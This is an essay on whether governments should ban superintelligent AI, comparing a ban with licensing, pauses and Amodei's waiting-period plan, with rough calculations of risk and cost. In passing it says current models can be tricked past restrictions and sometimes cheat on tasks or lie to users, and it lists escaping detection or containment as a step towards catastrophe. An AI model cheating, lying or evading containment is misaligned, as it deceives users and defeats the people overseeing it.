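China's government sounds more willing to accept international rules. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. However, he did not offer to stop China's AI development, and a country that is behind has an interest in rules that slow the leader. China could gain a lot from the draft treaty. It would no longer have to fear that America would get superintelligence first, and it could buy chips more easily, because members would normally approve sales to one another. The United States currently restricts chip sales to China.

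America and China would also have different opportunities to cheat. America has more chips it could use in secret and more experts to use them, but employees of its companies leak information, and its journalists can publish what they learn. China has fewer chips, though this matters less as methods improve, and its government can more easily keep people quiet. Each would therefore have reason to suspect the other, and might cheat because it expected the other to.

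A government's temptation to cheat depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Suppose a government expects its rival to obey the treaty, and values winning the race at 1, a catastrophe at −10 and obeying the treaty at 0. If it could never get caught, it would gain on average by cheating whenever it put the chance of catastrophe below about 9%. If it had a 66% chance of getting caught before it succeeded, and faced a punishment it valued at −0.2, it would gain only if it put the chance of catastrophe below about 6%. A government that believed the chance was 10%, as Scher and colleagues say many experts do, would have no reason to cheat even without a punishment. To deter one that believed it was 1%, with the same chance of getting caught, the punishment would have to be nearly half as bad as winning was good.

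## Is a ban better than a pause, licensing or slower progress?

A ban is the safest of these options if superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe and nobody can tell beforehand which systems are safe. If tests can identify the dangerous systems, licensing could prevent the same catastrophe while letting safe work continue. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that some AI work is risky, but they disagree, mainly about how large the danger is and how far to trust regulators.

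### The case for a simple line

A government can lift a ban that proves unnecessary, but nobody can reverse human extinction. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry already takes strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Cerón Uribe, the OpenAI researcher who endorsed the American bill, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026).

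A simple ban is also harder to weaken over time than a licensing system. Suppose companies apply to build 20 dangerous systems over several years, and a regulator has a 95% chance of correctly refusing each one. The chance that it refuses all 20 is 36%. The applicants would include some of the richest companies in the world, which could hire away the regulator's staff and argue that each new model is barely riskier than the last one approved. Under a ban, they would have to publicly persuade a legislature to change the law.

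A rule that binds everyone could also end a race that many participants dislike. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the 2025 statement, argued that neither America nor China "wins" by building something it can't control. In comments that Mowshowitz reprinted, he said Xi Jinping had personally asked for a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command, and he offered this as evidence that the two countries can agree. But the pledge required little sacrifice from either country, so it is weak evidence that they would give up something they badly want.

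These arguments work best when the line between legal and illegal research is simple. The American bill's precursor rule is vague, though, and the draft treaty needs a special division to decide which research is legal. Lobbyists could wear down that division much as they could a licensing agency.

### What people would lose

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He adds that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A ban on superintelligence would leave narrow medical systems legal, but Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up some beneficial AI abilities.

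A crude calculation suggests that the longer a ban lasts, the more it must reduce the risk of extinction to save lives on average. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 20 million avoidable deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a one-year ban would have to cut the chance of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. A 40-year ban would have to cut it by about 10 points, which is the entire risk that many experts see, according to Scher and colleagues.

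This calculation makes a ban look worse by assuming that superintelligence is available today, that narrow AI saves no lives in the meantime and that future generations don't count. It also assumes, in the ban's favor, that people would use the delay to make AI safer. The medical objection is therefore fairly weak against a ban of a few years and much stronger against one of several decades.

Daniel Castro rejects the 10% figure in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026). The centre is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules. Castro argues that no AI has ever become a self-improving agent with its own goal of killing people, so there is no record from which to calculate a probability. He adds that to cause extinction, AI would have to become vastly more capable,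 acquire goals that conflict with ours, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection or containment, and overcome any remaining obstacles. He compares the fear with past worries that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth.

He is right that the number is a guess, but the lack of a record doesn't support a low guess. Five steps that each have a 60% chance of following from the one before still give an overall chance of about 8%. Physicists also had good evidence that the collider was safe, since cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years, but nobody has similar evidence about superintelligence.

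### Permanent, and alone

Marcus accepts that the United States may need a pause, perhaps for several years, and he has wanted an AI agency since 2023. He still opposes the Sanders and Casar bill, because he thinks a permanent ban by the United States alone would guarantee that the country falls behind, and only another act of Congress could undo the ban. He also thinks the bill concentrates on hypothetical dangers and neglects present ones.

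Supporters can partly answer the objection that a ban is permanent by pointing out that Congress can repeal any law it passes. Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which suggests it need not last forever. But Congress has struggled to agree on even mild AI rules, so it might take years to repeal a strict one, even after the science had changed.

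*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a better answer on acting alone. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wants America to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Sanders and Casar include no such condition for resuming in their summary, so Marcus's objection applies to their bill much more than to Lifland's plan.

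### Safety research and stored-up progress

Researchers may need advanced AI to learn how to control it. Castro expects more capable models to help them find security flaws, look inside other models and test safeguards. Dean Ball had a similar worry about the 2025 statement. He said he would have stayed silent if it had simply read "we shouldn't do this ever", but he didn't see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe".

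Scher and colleagues would answer that researchers still have far easier problems to solve. People can still trick today's models into ignoring their restrictions, and the models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users, so researchers have plenty to work on without building stronger ones. But Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in very capable systems. This supports both sides, because researchers might need such a system to study those problems but might not survive the study. Supporters of a ban are betting that researchers can learn enough from weaker models first.

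A ban might also cause a sudden jump in training compute when it ends. Suppose a ten-year ban caps training runs at 10^24 operations, and a company could afford 10^26 today. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same budget will buy 1.6 × 10^27 operations by the end of the ban. The company could then train its next model with 1,600 times as much compute as its last. Without the ban, it would have built several models of intermediate size, and people could have learned from each one.

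Governments could reduce the jump by raising the cap gradually, which would take a little over three years at tenfold a year. The draft treaty would also restrict research on better chips, so prices might fall more slowly. A sudden collapse of the ban, for example because a member withdraws, is more dangerous because nobody would then be raising the cap gradually.

### Power and free speech

Ball also warned that only a global organisation with essentially unchecked power could stop everyone from building superintelligence. Another participant in the argument replied that countries already ban unsafe technologies without such an organisation. Mowshowitz thought Ball was offering a false choice between that organisation and building superintelligence at the first opportunity.

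In *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the American bill as an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech. It suspects that government control may be the bill's real purpose. It notes that Sanders also wants to fund public programmes from AI companies' wealth, which the ban would shrink.

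Milder rules give officials power too. An agency that licenses AI companies chooses which of them may go ahead, so it has more chances to reward its friends than one that must refuse everybody. But enforcing a ban on research requires much closer monitoring of people than licensing large training runs. Fear of government power is therefore a stronger argument against research restrictions than against a cap on compute.

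American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and counted posting code on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish it. A panel of appeals judges ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew the ruling to hear the case again, and the government then relaxed the rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in 2001 a third court upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas in it.

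A cap on training runs would probably survive a free-speech challenge, since running 10,000 chips for three months is more like operating a factory than publishing a book. A ban on publishing better training methods would be much easier to challenge. Supporters of a long ban need both rules, because a cap on compute becomes less effective as methods improve.

Some people object even to lawful limits on research, because nobody can predict where a line of inquiry will lead. Supporters of limits usually reply that societies already restrict some of what scientists may do, such as starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, while leaving them free to think and write about it. This reply is weaker in AI, where writing down a better algorithm can be most of the work of improving a system.

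### The milder measures

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. OpenAI's leaders want laboratories to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Amodei (2026) sets out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed a more modest request, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

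| Measure | What developers could do that a ban would forbid | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Build superintelligence, and use each model to improve the next after a wait | A failed test, or safety that lags behind capability |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Everything that is legal now | Nothing yet |
| Licensing | Build any system that the regulator approves | A refusal, or the loss of a licence |
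| Temporary pause | Resume all their work when the pause ends | The pause, while it lasts |

Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) summarises its five parts. If the law covered Larkfield, it would have to assess the risks when it started training Wren and again when staff began using Wren internally. Government testers or licensed outsiders would examine Wren, and could block its release or stop further training. Evaluators with much the same access as employees would work inside the company, as supervisors do at some banks. Larkfield would have to wait before using Wren to improve Heron. If Heron were going to cross a set level of capability, Larkfield could train or deploy it only if safety and security had improved to match.

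The newest idea is Amodei's proposal to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He proposes this instead of a precise definition of recursive self-improvement because he sees a broad spectrum, from AI that writes code for filtering data to AI that builds its successor with no human involvement.

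Larkfield trained Wren in January and put it to work on Heron in March, so a 60-day wait before using Wren would hardly have delayed the company. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that it postponed superintelligence by about four months, because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, postponing superintelligence by a year would require a wait of nearly six months.

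Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days, which would postpone superintelligence by 37 days in the same model. It will still use each new model for safety and security work during the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between the 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90 days to pressure from competitors and investors. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

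People who want a ban find this far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the plan's assumption that careful work can make the risks very small, but supports Amodei's wish to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm even when they obey the rules.

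David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked the plan from the opposite side as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was also suspicious when Amodei published his first essay in September, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Unlike Sacks, he wanted the industry to have less say over its own regulation. The November plan partly meets Karpf's objection by giving the government power to block training.

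The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI research. They haven't yet asked anyone to slow down, and they argued that no company or country can easily do so alone. Somebody who thinks superintelligence is close will object that progress continues while the tools are under development, and Castro would object to using them at all. One signatory warned that the idea works only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. Many of the tools would also help enforce a ban, so supporters of a ban have little reason to oppose the letter.

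Licensing would let Larkfield build Heron if it first convinced a regulator that Heron was safe enough. Marcus likes this because a high standard gives companies a reason to do the safety work, while a permanent ban gives them none. Scher and colleagues think a regulator can't set a meaningful standard without knowing how to align AI. Companies might complain that the paperwork favours large firms, which can spread its cost over more sales. Mowshowitz thinks nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and that developers can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Licensing would probably work as a ban for decades if the regulator accepted only a one in a million chance of disaster, but a regulator that accepted one in a hundred might approve something that most of the public would find terrifying.

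Amodei rejects even a temporary pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that it is possible to build AI safely. Lifland disagrees mostly with the last point. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so the slowdown would probably require an international agreement. A general pause would also stop harmless work on large models that a well-drafted ban on superintelligence would allow.

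### How would a ban end?

The 2025 statement sets two conditions for ending a ban, scientific consensus and public support, but doesn't specify who would decide when they have been met. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Even if the other 62% all gave lower figures, few people would call that a consensus on safety.

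A workable rule for lifting a ban might require 90% of a named panel to put the risk of catastrophe below 1%. People would fight over who sat on the panel. Employees of AI companies know the most about the systems but often own shares in the companies. After a 20-year ban, few people outside government might have recent experience of frontier research. National academies could choose the members, as they did for the commission on germline editing, but the Chinese government might not accept a panel chosen by a US academy.

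"Strong public buy-in" is even harder to measure. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. People came to accept mobile phones mainly by using them, but nobody can safely try out superintelligence first. Poll results also depend heavily on wording, and people in China can't campaign freely against their government's view. In a democracy, a vote in the legislature is probably the most practical substitute, but it would leave out everyone elsewhere who shares the risk.

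Whether a ban is better also depends on who would have to agree to end it. Under the draft treaty, America and China would presumably both have to agree, so either could prolong the ban if it expected to lose the race that followed. Under the American bill, Congress would have to repeal the ban.

Bans can easily outlast the reasons for them, because an official who approves a system that causes a disaster will get the blame, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if the official had approved a safe system sooner. Congress, for example, has renewed the American rule on edited embryos year after year without settling the policy behind it.

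An expiry date creates the opposite danger, that a ban will end while it is still needed. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Opponents of an AI ban would only need to block one renewal vote, perhaps in a year when nothing had gone wrong and the danger seemed exaggerated.

Regular reviews avoid both problems but bring back the risk of error that makes licensing difficult. If a panel reviewed the ban every year and had a 2% chance each time of wrongly declaring superintelligence safe, the chance of at least one mistake over 20 years would be 33%. Requiring a second panel to agree would reduce the risk, but by less than it seems, because both panels would probably rely on the same tests. Governments could also keep the ban until a legislature votes to relax it, then raise the limits in small steps. If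 a new model behaved badly, they could stop at that step, provided the model was still weak enough for people to switch off.
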